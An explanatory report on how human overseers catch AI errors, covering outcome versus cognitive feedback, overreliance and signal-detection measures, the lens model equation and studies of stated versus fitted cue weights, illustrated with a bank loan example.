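# Resolving disagreements between human overseers and AI by exposing decision structure

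## Overseers, two kinds of feedback, and how error-catching is measured

Human oversight of AI means having a person check what an AI system produces and step in when something is wrong. The overseer is the person who must accept, reject or correct the AI's judgment, such as a radiologist who reviews a scan that a diagnostic system has already marked. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide the job into monitoring and intervening. They wrote the paper partly in response to Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems.

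When an overseer and an AI disagree, whoever runs the system can give the overseer two kinds of feedback. The first is who turned out to be right. The second is which information each side used, how much weight it gave each piece, and how it reasoned to its judgment. Psychologists began working with the second kind in the 1960s, in studies of how people make judgments under uncertainty. For AI oversight, the better kind is the one that helps the overseer catch the AI's errors, because an overseer who only learns to accept the AI's answers more often provides little protection.

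### A disagreement over a loan

A woman applies to a bank for a loan of £15,000. She has worked for the same employer for nine years, earns £38,000, and spends 45% of her income repaying other debts. The bank's model recommends rejecting the application. The loan officer, who makes the final decision, would approve it.

Each of those facts is a cue, a piece of information available to a judge. A cue weight is how strongly a judge's verdicts depend on one cue. The officer gives heavy weight to nine years in one job, while the model's verdict depends almost entirely on the debt ratio. A judgment policy is the rule by which a judge turns cues into verdicts. Few people could write theirs down accurately, so researchers infer it by collecting verdicts on many cases with varying cues and estimating which cues the verdicts follow. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*,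 note from the older literature that the weights people report only partly match the weights recovered from their judgments, so an officer who claims to look at debt first may be wrong.

Both verdicts predict the outcome, meaning the true answer, which here is whether the applicant would repay. The lens model, a standard tool for studying judgment, compares how the cues relate to the outcome with how the judge uses them. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* gives a medical example. Physicians looked at biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease and estimated how long each patient would live, and the researcher compared these estimates with how many months each patient survived. A feature of the slide might be strongly related to survival but barely affect the physician's estimate, or the reverse.

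### What each kind of feedback would tell the officer

Outcome feedback gives people the true answer to each case after they have judged it. If the officer lends, the bank will know in a few years whether the woman repaid and can tell the officer. If the officer declines, nobody learns whether she would have repaid. Even when the result is known, a single case is weak evidence about the officer's judgment, because repayment also depends on luck, such as a job loss or an inheritance. According to research that *Lifting the curse of knowing* draws on, outcome feedback works best in simple, predictable tasks where people can trace what led to their mistake, and lending doesn't fit that description well.

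Cognitive feedback is information about the structure of the task, about a judge's policy, or about the match between the two. Johnson (1990), in *The Effects of Outcome and Process Feedback on Performance*, traces the idea to work by Todd and Hammond in 1965 and puts the contrast simply: outcome feedback concerns how accurate a response was, and cognitive feedback concerns what underlies that accuracy. Balzer, Sulsky and colleagues (1992), in *Task information, cognitive information, or functional validity information*, worked with three components that an earlier review had separated. For the loan officer they might look like this:

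- Task information, about how the cues relate to the outcome. Among the bank's past borrowers, the debt ratio predicted default well and years in the job predicted it poorly.
- Information about the judge's policy, which Balzer and his co-workers call cognitive information. Over the last 300 applications, years in the job moved this officer's verdicts more than any other cue.
- Information about the match between task and policy, or functional validity information. The officer's verdicts correlate 0.35 with repayment.

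That scheme assumes one judge, but an overseer and an AI are two. Suppose the bank shows the officer that the debt ratio carries more than half the weight in the model's recommendations. This is information about the model's policy, and it is also task information only to the extent that the model is accurate. The officer is there for the cases where it isn't. An officer who treats the model's weights as facts about borrowers will adopt its mistakes along with what it gets right. The 1992 study gives this distinction some experimental support, since task information improved people's judgments and information about their own policies did not.

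The two kinds of feedback also differ in when they can help. An outcome arrives after the decision, so it can improve only the officer's handling of later applicants. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, remark that if the truth were available at decision time, the AI's prediction would be redundant. Decision structure consists of the cues behind a verdict, their weights, how the judge combines them, and the reasoning steps. The officer can see all of this while the application is still open.

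Suppose the screen shows that the debt ratio drove the recommendation, and the officer knows from a phone call that morning that the applicant has just paid off her largest debt. The officer now has a specific reason to overrule the model, which they could not have had without seeing what the model relied on. Without the call, the officer sees a reasonable explanation, debts at 45% of income, and defers to the model, even though the explanation would look just as reasonable if the applicant were going to repay the loan in full.

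### Why agreement is not the goal

In both versions of the story the display changes what the officer knows, and in the second it ends the disagreement. Whether that is good news depends on who was right to begin with. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) distinguishes four results for cases where one side starts out right and the other wrong:

| At the start | Overseer keeps the first answer | Overseer switches to the AI's answer |
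|---|---|---|
| Overseer right, AI wrong | AI's error caught | AI's error adopted |
| Overseer wrong, AI right | Overseer's error kept | Overseer's error corrected |

A display that makes officers more willing to switch to the AI's answer will increase both the number of errors they correct and the number they adopt. Agreement rises by the sum of the two. If the AI is usually right, accuracy also rises, which makes the display look even better.

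Acceptance rates are no more informative. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) considers an AI that is right two times in three and a person who follows two thirds of its recommendations. If the person rejects only the wrong recommendations, every final decision is correct. If they reject only right ones, a third of the decisions are correct. The range of possible accuracy narrows as the person follows the AI more often, until someone who follows every recommendation is exactly as accurate as the AI.

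So oversight has to be measured by the errors themselves. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue that reliable error detection is crucial to effective oversight. They count unfair outputs as errors along with inaccurate ones, so someone must first choose a standard of fairness. Gaube and her co-authors treat error detection as the second of three increasingly demanding aims. The first is a safe handover when the AI fails or reaches the limits of its competence, and the third is a team that outperforms both of its members.

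### Overreliance, underreliance and weight on advice

Overreliance is accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these behaviours from trust, which is a state of mind. An officer who distrusts the model but approves its wrong recommendations because they are too busy to check them is still overrelying on it.

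To measure overreliance or underreliance, a researcher has to split the results by whether the AI was right. The catch rate is the share of wrong AI answers that the overseer rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right AI answers that the overseer rejects. The overreliance rate is then one minus the catch rate, and the underreliance rate is the false-alarm rate.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured overreliance in different ways. Ten counted every acceptance of a wrong answer. Another ten counted only cases where the person had started with a different answer, because an officer who would have declined the woman anyway has not relied on the AI. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) applies the same restriction, defining reliance as the probability that the decision-maker chooses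 the AI's answer, given that it differs from the human's.

The narrower count is better for studying influence because it isolates the advice's effect on the person. It requires everyone to answer before seeing the AI's answer, which most of the experiments in the review had them do. The wider count seems better for judging a safeguard, because an error that the overseer and the AI would both have made independently still goes uncaught.

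Where the answer is a number and not a yes or no, researchers often use weight on advice, the distance a person moves from their first estimate towards the AI's:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

Suppose the officer would first lend £10,000, the model proposes £20,000, and the officer settles on £14,000. The weight on advice is 4,000 / 10,000, or 0.4. A weight of 0 means the officer kept the original figure, and 1 means the officer adopted the model's. If the officer's first figure matches the model's, the weight is undefined because the denominator is zero. Weight on advice also does not depend on which figure is more accurate. A high weight is good when the AI's figure is better and bad when it is worse, so here too the two kinds of case must be separated before the measure can be used to study errors.

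All of these measures come from tasks with a definite answer, and they fit large language models less well. Ibrahim and her co-authors point out that a prose answer can be partly right, and that a person may accept its argument but reject its recommendation, or the reverse. A long conversation may have no single moment of acceptance. One remedy they list is a controlled study with planted errors, where the researcher knows in advance which errors there are to catch.

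### Sensitivity and the rejection threshold

The catch rate is inadequate on its own because an overseer who rejects everything catches every error. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which sets out how to test people's use of AI, warns that a test scoring only the errors caught rewards suspicion. It proposes including true but surprising statements alongside the errors and counting false alarms as well.

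Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to describe how observers pick out a faint signal from noise, combines the two rates. It models each AI answer as producing some amount of doubt in the overseer, who rejects the answer if the doubt passes a certain level, called the rejection threshold. Wrong answers produce more doubt on average, but some right answers produce more doubt than some wrong ones. How many errors the overseer catches depends on the rejection threshold and, separately, on sensitivity, which is how far apart wrong and right answers are in the doubt they produce.

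If doubt follows a bell curve of the same width for both sorts of answer, both quantities follow from the two rates. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas, which for an overseer become:

d' = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −[z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] / 2

Here d' is sensitivity and c is the rejection threshold, the "criterion" of that title. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.7) is about 0.52 and z(0.3) is about −0.52. A d' of 0 means the overseer cannot tell wrong answers from right ones. A c of 0 puts the threshold halfway between the two curves. A positive c means the overseer needs more doubt than that to reject an answer, and so accepts more of them.

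*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which used language models as overseers, explains why two numbers are needed: accuracy can change because the overseer sees the difference better or because it has become more suspicious, and the two call for opposite remedies. The same holds when the overseer becomes less suspicious. An explanation that raises d' has helped the overseer see the difference, while one that changes only c has made the overseer more or less willing to say no, which a bank could also do by sending a memo.

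A rate of exactly 0 or 1 makes z infinite, which often happens when a test contains only a few errors. A common correction adds 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total, so an overseer who catches all 5 errors gets a rate of 5.5 / 6, or 92%. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applies signal detection theory to advice-taking and counts accepting correct advice, rather than catching an error, as a hit. Swapping the labels this way leaves d' unchanged but reverses the sign of c.

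### One hundred applications

An invented example shows how much these measures can differ. Suppose the model is right on 80 of 100 applications, which is close to the 77% accuracy of the AI across the ten datasets that Berger and his co-workers analysed. Working alone, the officer is right on 70% of applications, both where the model is right and where it is wrong. If a verdict that differs from the model's counts as a rejection, the officer accepts 56 of the 80 right recommendations and rejects 14 of the 20 wrong ones.

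The bank then adds an explanation to each recommendation. The officer now accepts 95% of the right ones and catches 20% of the wrong ones.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted, of 80 | 56 | 76 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected, of 20 | 14 | 4 |
| Correct final decisions, of 100 | 70 | 80 |
| Catch rate | 70% | 20% |
| False-alarm rate | 30% | 5% |
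| Sensitivity (d') | 1.05 | 0.80 |
| Rejection threshold (c) | 0 | 1.24 |

The officer's accuracy has risen by ten points to 80, the same score the officer would get by approving every recommendation unread. The officer now accepts 20 more right recommendations but also lets through 10 more wrong ones, stopping only 4 of the model's 20 errors, down from 14.

Most of the change comes from the officer's greater readiness to accept. If only the threshold (c) had moved, with sensitivity (d') still at 1.05, the officer would have caught about 5 errors. If only d' had fallen, with c still at 0, the officer would have caught about 13. The fall in d' is not solid evidence of harm, because with one officer and 100 cases its standard error is about 0.5, twice the size of the fall. The shift in c is much too large to be due to chance.

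Real experiments produce similar patterns. For instance, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) found in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* that showing people the separate assessments behind an AI's verdict on used-car prices made the advice more persuasive but didn't make its errors easier to detect.

Whether the explanation helped the officer depends on how bad a missed error is compared with a false alarm. With so many right recommendations, a reluctance to reject makes sense, and *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* counts leniency as overreliance only when the threshold is too lenient for the stakes. Without the explanation, the officer misses 6 errors and raises 24 false alarms. With it, the officer misses 16 and raises 4. If a missed error is exactly twice as bad as a false alarm, the two results are equally bad. If it is more than twice as bad, as a missed tumour surely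 is compared with a second look at a healthy scan, the explanation has made the outcome worse even though it raised accuracy by ten points.

Some researchers set a stricter test called complementarity, which a team passes only if it is more accurate than both the human alone and the AI alone. The officer with the explanation fails it, because 80 correct decisions only equals the model's score. But an officer could easily pass the test while missing three errors in four. With a d' of 1.05 and a threshold of 1.24, the officer would make nearly 82 correct decisions, more than either the model or the unaided officer. No other threshold does noticeably better at that sensitivity, so to improve further the officer has to get better at telling wrong recommendations from right ones. With a d' of 2 and the best threshold for that sensitivity, the officer would make 89 correct decisions and catch 12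 of the 20 errors.

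## Why two judges disagree: different weights or uneven use of them

When the loan officer and the bank's model reach opposite verdicts, they may be giving the cues different weights. Or they may use the same weights, but the officer applies them unevenly from one application to the next. Telling these two cases apart requires many verdicts from each side and a method that psychologists built on the lens model in the 1960s.

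### From one judge to two

In Egon Brunswik's lens model, the cues are a lens between the true answer and the judge's estimate of it. In the study of Hodgkin's disease, the cues were the features of the slide, the true answer was the patient's survival, and the judge was the physician estimating it.

In 1965 the psychologist Kenneth Hammond added a second judge on the same side of the lens as the first. He argued that two people could be in conflict purely because they think about a problem differently, even if their motives and values don't clash (Dhami and Olsson, *Evolution of the interpersonal conflict paradigm*, 2008). Comparing the two judges doesn't require knowing the true answer. This is useful to the bank, which has to deal with a disagreement years before it learns whether the applicant repaid.

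### Capturing a judgment policy

Before comparing two policies, a researcher has to estimate them, which psychologists call policy capturing. Suppose the officer scores 100 applications by how willing they would be to lend, and the model scores the same 100. The researcher converts each cue to a common scale by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that a weight on income in pounds is comparable with a weight on years in a job. A linear regression then finds the weights that come closest to reproducing the officer's scores:

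officer's score = w₁ × years in job + w₂ × income + w₃ × low debt + error

Running the same regression on the model's scores gives the model's weights. If the verdicts are yes or no, researchers use logistic regression, which estimates how much each cue shifts the odds of a yes.

Telling different weights from uneven use of them takes a lot of verdicts. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined lens-model results from 259 task environments, in which the average participant made 88 judgments. An AI can judge as many cases as the researcher likes, so its policy is easier to estimate. *JudgeProfile* (2026) fitted weights to several language models' verdicts on pairs of answers. Two halves of the same model's verdicts gave nearly the same weights, with reliabilities from 0.911 to 0.986, while the weights of different models correlated only 0.609 on average. Two AI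 judges can therefore have stable policies that differ considerably.

### The equation for agreement

Once the researcher has both policies, the lens model equation splits the agreement between the judges into its sources:

rA = G·R₁·R₂ + C·√(1 − R₁²)·√(1 − R₂²)

- rA is the agreement itself, the correlation between the two judges' actual verdicts. It is 1 if their scores rise and fall in perfect step and 0 if they are unrelated.
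- G is policy similarity, the correlation between the verdicts that the two fitted policies would give.
- R₁ and R₂ are the judges' consistency. Each is the correlation between a judge's actual verdicts and the ones that judge's own fitted policy would give.
- C is the correlation between the errors, meaning the parts of the two judges' verdicts that the regressions fail to reproduce.

C is the hardest term to interpret. It will be positive if both judges respond to something the researcher didn't list, such as a well-written covering letter, or if both use a listed cue in the same non-linear way. Researchers often assume C is zero, and how much that assumption matters depends on how consistent the judges are. For two people with a consistency of 0.80, the human average in Karelaia and Hogarth's data, C could add up to 0.36 to their agreement. If one judge has a consistency of 0.98, as an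 AI might, and the other 0.70, C can add at most 0.14.

When the cues are standardised and uncorrelated with one another, G is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of weights. Suppose the officer's weights on years in the job, income and low debt are (0.8, 0.6, 0), and the bank uses a model that gives income some weight, with weights (0, 0.6, 0.8). Multiplying the lists cue by cue and adding the results gives 0 + 0.36 + 0 = 0.36. The cosine is this sum divided by the product of the two lists' lengths. Each length is √(0.64 + 0.36) = 1, so G is 0.36. All of the similarity comes from income, the only cue that both judges use. Doubling every weight of one judge would leave G unchanged, because only the relative sizes of the weights matter.

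The table applies the equation to two officers, with C set to zero. One has the same policy as the AI but applies it unevenly, while the other has a different policy and applies it as consistently as the AI applies its own. The last two rows assume that scores follow a bell curve and that each judge approves the higher-scoring half of the applicants.

| | Uneven officer, same policy as the AI | Steady officer, different policy |
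|---|---|---|
| Policy similarity (G) | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Officer's consistency (R) | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| AI's consistency (R) | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Agreement (rA) | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Opposite verdicts, of 100 | 26 | 27 |
| Opposite verdicts if both applied their policies perfectly | 0 | 25 |

A bank that recorded only how often its officers disagreed with the AI could not tell these two officers apart, but they need different help. The uneven officer already has the same weights as the AI, so showing them the AI's weights would be useless. This officer needs a way to apply the weights more steadily, such as a checklist. A checklist would change almost nothing for the steady officer. It would be more useful to compare that officer's weights with the AI's and ask why they differ.

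### False disagreement and false agreement

Dhami and Olsson call it false disagreement when two judges agree in principle but differ in practice because at least one of them is inconsistent. All 26 of the uneven officer's disagreements with the AI are of this kind. Such disagreement can persist. In some early experiments on conflict, people's policies grew more alike, but they applied them less consistently, so they kept disagreeing about as much as before.

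False agreement is the reverse, where judges with different policies reach the same verdict because of inconsistency. An officer who normally cares about job history might be struck by one applicant's debts at the end of a long day and decline the loan, just as the model did. This seems more dangerous for oversight than false disagreement, because a disagreement gives someone a reason to look at the file again. When the judges agree, the bank usually closes the file and may assume that two independent judges found the same problem.

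An overseer can have a good reason for a judgment that the regression treats as inconsistent, so greater consistency isn't always an improvement. The officer who learned from a phone call that the applicant had paid off her largest debt was right to depart from their usual policy. But because the call isn't among the listed cues, it lowers the officer's R just as fatigue would. Karelaia and Hogarth found signs of such unlisted knowledge in studies that compared people's judgments with known outcomes. The C term was larger where people had to identify the cues themselves (0.13) than where the researcher provided them (0.03), and accuracy tended to be higher where C was larger.

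On average, though, people's departures from their own policies made their judgments less accurate. The judgments in these studies correlated 0.55 with the outcome, and Karelaia and Hogarth estimate that the judges' own fitted policies, applied without variation, would have reached 0.64. This is a good reason to apply a policy consistently in general, but an officer who may never depart from policy cannot use the phone call. Asking officers to give a reason for each departure would discourage careless departures and still allow the rest.

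### Correlated cues, non-linear models and simple rules

In real files the cues are usually correlated. For example, people who have held a job for a long time may tend to have less debt. Suppose those two cues correlate 0.5. The officer's weights are still (0.8, 0.6, 0) and the model's (0, 0.6, 0.8), so the cosine is still 0.36. But G, the similarity of the verdicts, rises to 0.68, because the officer's most heavily weighted cue is now correlated with the model's. At a correlation of 0.9, G would be 0.94.

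The officer and the model would then agree about almost everyone, and the bank might conclude that they think alike. But they would disagree about the rare applicant with a long job history and heavy debts, like the woman with nine years in one job and 45% of her income going to other lenders. Calculating both numbers is useful because a low cosine with a high G means that the judges agree only as long as the cues stay correlated.

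Correlated cues also make the weights harder to estimate. If two cues nearly always rise and fall together, it is hard to tell from the verdicts which one the judge was using. Researchers can avoid this by inventing cases in which the cues vary independently. Most of the laboratory experiments in Karelaia and Hogarth's collection had little or no correlation among the cues. But some of the invented cases will be unlike any the judge would meet at work.

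This kind of regression also assumes that judges add up their cues, and an AI may do something more complicated. For example, a model might approve an application if income and loan size are both above average or both below it, and otherwise reject it. If the two are independent and symmetrically distributed, neither one alone helps predict the verdict. A linear regression will then give both a weight of zero and the model a consistency of zero, even though the model always follows its rule. A low R for an AI may therefore mean that the researcher fitted the wrong kind of policy. An easy check is to submit the same file twice and see whether the verdict changes.

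*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), which reviews the older research, reports that linear models fit human judgments quite well and that non-linear components usually explain little of the variation. It also notes that people apply their weights unevenly, and more unevenly as the number of cues grows, while language models are often more consistent than people are.

*Whose Alignment?* (Weller and Barkett, 2026) provides some evidence that weighted sums can describe language models too. Weller and Barkett had five models assess applicants from a German credit dataset, which they treat as a record of a bank's past decisions. They then measured how well a regression on the cues could separate approvals from rejections, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The regression scored between 0.91 and 0.94 for the five models but only 0.78 for the bank.

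People may also use rules simpler than a weighted sum. One is take-the-best, in which a person looks at the most informative cue and moves on to the next only if that one doesn't settle the matter. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people choose between homes to rent or films to watch and found that only 40% used the full weighted sum. *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* (Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber, 2026) cites experiments in which a majority used take-the-best only when they had to pay to look up cues, saw them one at a time and received feedback. In the other settings, most people weighed and added. These results are compatible because the rental and film study included simplifying rules other than take-the-best, and because how much people simplify depends on the task.

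Regression can represent a person who relies on a single cue by giving that cue all the weight. It misrepresents people who use different cues for different cases because, as both Scholten and colleagues and Karelaia and Hogarth point out, it fits one fixed set of weights to all of a person's judgments. An officer who looks at debt first, and considers job history only when the debts are middling, will appear to use both cues all the time but apply them inconsistently.

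### When there is no list of cues

Much of what overseers check is now prose, which must be divided into cues before it can be analyzed this way. In a second study, Weller and Barkett took 1,000 decisions of the European Court of Human Rights on the right to a fair trial and used a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, to code each case for 45 yes-or-no features, such as delays or problems with access to a lawyer. They then fitted one set of weights to the court's decisions and a separate set to the verdicts of each of ten language models.

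The cosine between a model's weights and the court's ranged from −0.21 to 0.84. Models whose weights resembled the court's also tended to reach the court's verdicts, with a correlation of 0.85 across models and prompting conditions. So the method can work on legal text. But the features predicted the court's decisions only moderately well, scoring 0.71 where 0.5 is guessing, which means that much of what influenced the judges was either missing from the list or did not combine additively. The choice of coder may also matter. GPT-5.4-mini, which had coded the cases, had the highest cosine, though Grok 4.1 Fast scored almost the same without having coded any. Weller and Barkett acknowledge that a different set of cues could change the measured policies.

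Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, points out that researchers can inspect a language model's internal states, whereas they can only infer a person's use of cues from their judgments. He asked six open-weight models, and versions of them further trained as assistants, whether German texts were written by a human or an AI. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal states separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not and often ranked the texts the wrong way round. A regression on the answers would have shown that the models used the relevant cues poorly, but not that they represented those cues internally. A person's judgments, too, would look the same whether they had missed a cue or noticed it and failed to use it.

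### The weights people state and the weights they use

Asking people what they weigh would be much quicker, but psychologists have long questioned whether to trust the answers. An October 2026 study, *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, examines this question in a setting close to AI oversight, where people score language models' answers. Chen and colleagues used PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Its participants first rated from 0 to 100 how important various qualities were to them in an AI's answers, such as being factual, safe or creative. Each participant then held a handful of conversations. At the start of every conversation, up to four models answered the same prompt, and the participant scored each answer from 1 to 100. The analysis covers seven qualities and 29,347 answers from 21 models, scored by 1,396 people.

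To see what earned higher scores, the researchers measured twelve features of each answer's text. They designed seven to stand for the seven qualities, using the number of cautionary phrases, for example, as a sign of safety. The other five, including length, formatting and refusals, covered things the survey had not asked about. Length mattered most. Among answers to the same prompt, an answer one standard deviation longer received 5.56 more points, while an answer with more cautionary phrases gained only 0.05 points.

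If people know their own weights, those who rank safety highest among their priorities should reward cautionary phrases more than others do, and likewise for the other qualities. On average, ranking a quality one standard deviation higher raised the reward for the matching feature by 0.09 points (standard error 0.08), which is indistinguishable from no effect.

People's stated priorities did predict their scores when the researchers measured the qualities by other participants' opinions of how factual, safe or creative each model's answers were, instead of by counting phrases. The average effect was 0.93 points, and it vanished (−0.06) when the researchers deliberately paired each priority with the wrong quality. So people who said they valued factual answers did give relatively higher scores to models that others found factual. They seemed to know their own priorities, but they weren't rewarding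 the names and numbers that the researchers had counted as signs of factual content.

People who had asked for shorter answers in their other conversations rewarded length less, and knowing how they ranked the seven qualities did not detectably improve the prediction made from those requests. An overseer who says "I look for accuracy" may therefore be sincere and even right, but that statement won't reveal that longer answers impress them, whereas asking directly about length might.

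The comparison between text features and other people's opinions deserves caution because the researchers added it after writing their analysis plan. People's opinions of the models on the seven qualities were correlated at 0.92 on average, which makes it difficult to separate one quality from another, although the mismatched pairings suggest that the effect isn't just a liking for good models. The study also couldn't estimate individuals' policies. People had a median of six conversations each, and weights estimated from one half of a person's conversations correlated only 0.02 with weights from the other half. A bank trying to fit an officer's policy from a week of disagreements would have the same problem.

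People report their own weights much more accurately when the question and the measurement use the same cues. In the rental and film study, Morris and colleagues listed nine attributes for every option, collected 100 choices from each person and then asked how much weight they had given each attribute. Stated and fitted weights correlated 0.80 and 0.86 on average in two studies of rental homes, and 0.57 in the study of films. Morris and colleagues argue that experiments from the 1970s and 1980s misjudged how well people know themselves because earlier researchers assumed that everyone used a weighted sum. Asking may therefore work fairly well for a loan officer whose form has nine boxes, but it is much less likely to work for someone who checks essays.

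AI systems can report their weights too, with mixed accuracy. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on thousands of example choices that followed randomly generated weights, without showing them the weights. The models' reports correlated about 0.5 with the weights fitted to their later choices, and about 0.75 after training on examples of accurate reports. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) cautions that the training may have taught the models a fact about themselves, which they could report without observing their own decisions. For an overseer who only needs the right weights, that distinction matters less than whether the reports stay accurate after the model's behaviour changes.

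Newer models seem to be better at reporting how they made a choice. In *Worth the Weight*, GPT-4o was less accurate than people about how it had chosen between homes, while three more advanced models were at least as accurate as people. But *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) found that models' direct reports only partly identified what had driven their choices. In Weller and Barkett's credit study, an officer who relied on Claude Haiku 4.5's importance labels would have worried about the wrong cue. The model labelled an applicant's status as a foreign worker highly important in 56.8% of cases, but its fitted weight on that cue was 0.15, compared with the bank's 0.13, and fell to 0.03 after the researchers described the bank's policy in the prompt.

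### Which judge is right

Swapping the officer and the model would leave every term in the equation for agreement unchanged, so the equation gives no reason to favour one over the other. A high G doesn't show that either judge's policy is good. The bank in the German data had given noticeable weight to applicants' sex and marital status and to whether they were foreign workers, and a model that matched its policy perfectly would have done the same. Weller and Barkett say that their method cannot determine whether such a match reflects real signs of risk or discrimination.

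The bank needs repayment outcomes to find out which judge is right. It can then substitute repayment for one judge in the same equation to measure the other judge's accuracy. G becomes the match between the judge's policy and the best weights for predicting repayment, and one of the two R terms becomes the predictability of repayment from the cues. Suppose this predictability is 0.6, repayment follows the model's weights of (0, 0.6, 0.8), and both judges have a consistency of 0.98. The model's verdicts then correlate 0.59 with repayment and the officer's only 0.21. If repayment follows the officer's weights instead, these two correlations are swapped, but the agreement between officer and model is still 0.35.

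Even a bank that knows the model is the better judge doesn't know who is right about a particular applicant. Suppose for simplicity that the scores again follow bell curves, that half of all applicants would repay and that each judge approves half. If repayment follows the model's weights, the officer and the model will disagree about 39 applications in 100. The model will be right in 26 of those cases and the officer in 13, so the officer could catch 13 of the model's 30 errors. If the officer adopted the model's weights, their accuracy would rise from 57% to 70%, and they would wrongly dispute only 4 or 5 of the model's decisions instead of 26. But they would catch only 4 or 5 of its errors instead of 13.

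## What overseers learn from being told who was right

Suppose the bank tells the loan officer, when each loan ends, whether the borrower repaid. The officer could use these results to correct their own cue weights, to judge how accurate the model is overall, or to learn which of its recommendations to doubt. The last of these matters most for catching errors and is also the hardest to learn from outcomes.

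### How little one result says

Because repayment depends partly on luck, even the best policy in the earlier example was wrong on about 30 applications in 100. An officer who already used the best weights would be told about these errors, and any change they made to the weights in response would make their policy worse.

Even choosing between two known policies takes many results. Suppose the officer knows that either their own weights or the model's are right, and at first thinks both equally likely. In that example, the judge with the right weights won two disputes in three, so a single result moves the odds only to 2 to 1. To be 95% sure, the officer needs one side to have won five more disputes than the other. That takes about 14 disputes on average, or roughly 36 applications. The bank would have to lend to all of those applicants to see the results.

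Usually neither side has exactly the right weights, so an overseer can't tell from a result which weight to change. If the officer approves the woman's loan and she defaults, the officer may have given too much weight to her nine years in one job or too little to her debts. Or the officer may have judged her well, and she defaulted only because she later lost her job.

The officer can learn the model's overall accuracy more easily than its accuracy on a rare kind of applicant. After 20 results from a model that is right 80% of the time, the officer's estimate of its overall accuracy would typically be off by about 9 percentage points. But suppose the model does badly on people with long job histories and heavy debts, who make up one applicant in 20. Only about one of those 20 results would involve such a person, and the officer would need about 400 results to see 20 of them.

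### Outcomes in tasks with several cues

Psychologists have studied this kind of learning in the laboratory since the 1950s. A participant sees several cues, predicts the outcome and then sees the true answer, often for hundreds of cases. According to *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect* (Sieck and Arkes, 2005), Hammond, Summers and Deane found in 1973 that participants who saw the true answers performed worse than those who didn't. The participants without answers must have already known something about the task, since nobody can learn an unknown rule from no information, and seeing the answers seems to have interfered with what the others knew.

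Sieck and Arkes cite a 1986 study's explanation that people tend to try a different rule after a wrong prediction. Because the cues predict the outcome imperfectly, people can't tell whether the rule they abandoned was the best one. Learning the outcomes would then lower a judge's consistency (R in the lens model).

*The Effect of Different Types of Feedback in Multiple-Cue Probability Learning* added periodic summaries to the case-by-case answers in an experiment where 972 people each made 300 predictions from yes-or-no cues. None of the summaries improved performance either, and every type except the percentage of correct answers made it worse. Weston, Newell and colleagues (2009), in *The effectiveness of feedback in multiple-cue probability learning*, later found that extra feedback could help in such tasks if it let people work out whether each cue pointed towards the outcome or away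 from it. Many participants had apparently not learned this from the answers alone.

People can, however, learn from outcomes if they see enough of them and the task stays the same. Sieck and Arkes cite a study in which expert bridge players were extremely accurate in judging their chances of making a contract. The study's author attributed this to long practice at a highly structured game with regular results. Sieck and Arkes also cite an experiment in which people who had studied 240 fictitious patients and their diseases diagnosed new patients better than people who had studied 80.

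The task in their own first experiment was less orderly. 114 students guessed from five cues, such as age and religious attendance, whether a prospective juror favoured letting terminally ill people end their own lives. Half the students saw the juror's real answer after each of the first 120 cases. On the next 60 cases, without feedback, students who had seen the answers were right 62% of the time and the others 61%. Either group could have reached about 70% by relying on the best single cue.

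About half the students could also click a button to see the prediction of a statistical equation, which was right on 74% of new cases. Those who had seen outcomes looked at the prediction on 30% of cases and the others on 43%, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups were right 65% of the time, so seeing outcomes had not made the students more accurate. But it made them somewhat more modest in hindsight. They estimated that they had been right in 49% of their disagreements with the equation, while the others estimated 61%. The true figure was about 25% for both groups.

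These averages also give a rough estimate of how well the students caught the equation's errors. If we count any verdict that differed from the equation's as a rejection, the students rejected about a fifth of its wrong answers and about a fifth of its right ones, so their sensitivity (d') was roughly zero.

### Outcomes against feature weights

In *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?*, Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2021) compared outcome feedback with one kind of decision structure, the weights a model gives its cues. They ran two experiments with the same design and different participants, 800 in the first and 711 in the second, and published the study in 2024 as *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*.

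Participants read profiles of couples who had met at speed-dating events. A profile listed each person's age and race, their ratings of each other on qualities such as attractiveness and ambition, and how similar their interests were. Participants estimated the chance, from 0 to 100%, that the couple would want a second date. They did this for 12 couples, two of them for practice. They then went through the same couples again and could revise each estimate after seeing the prediction of a model that was about 79% accurate.

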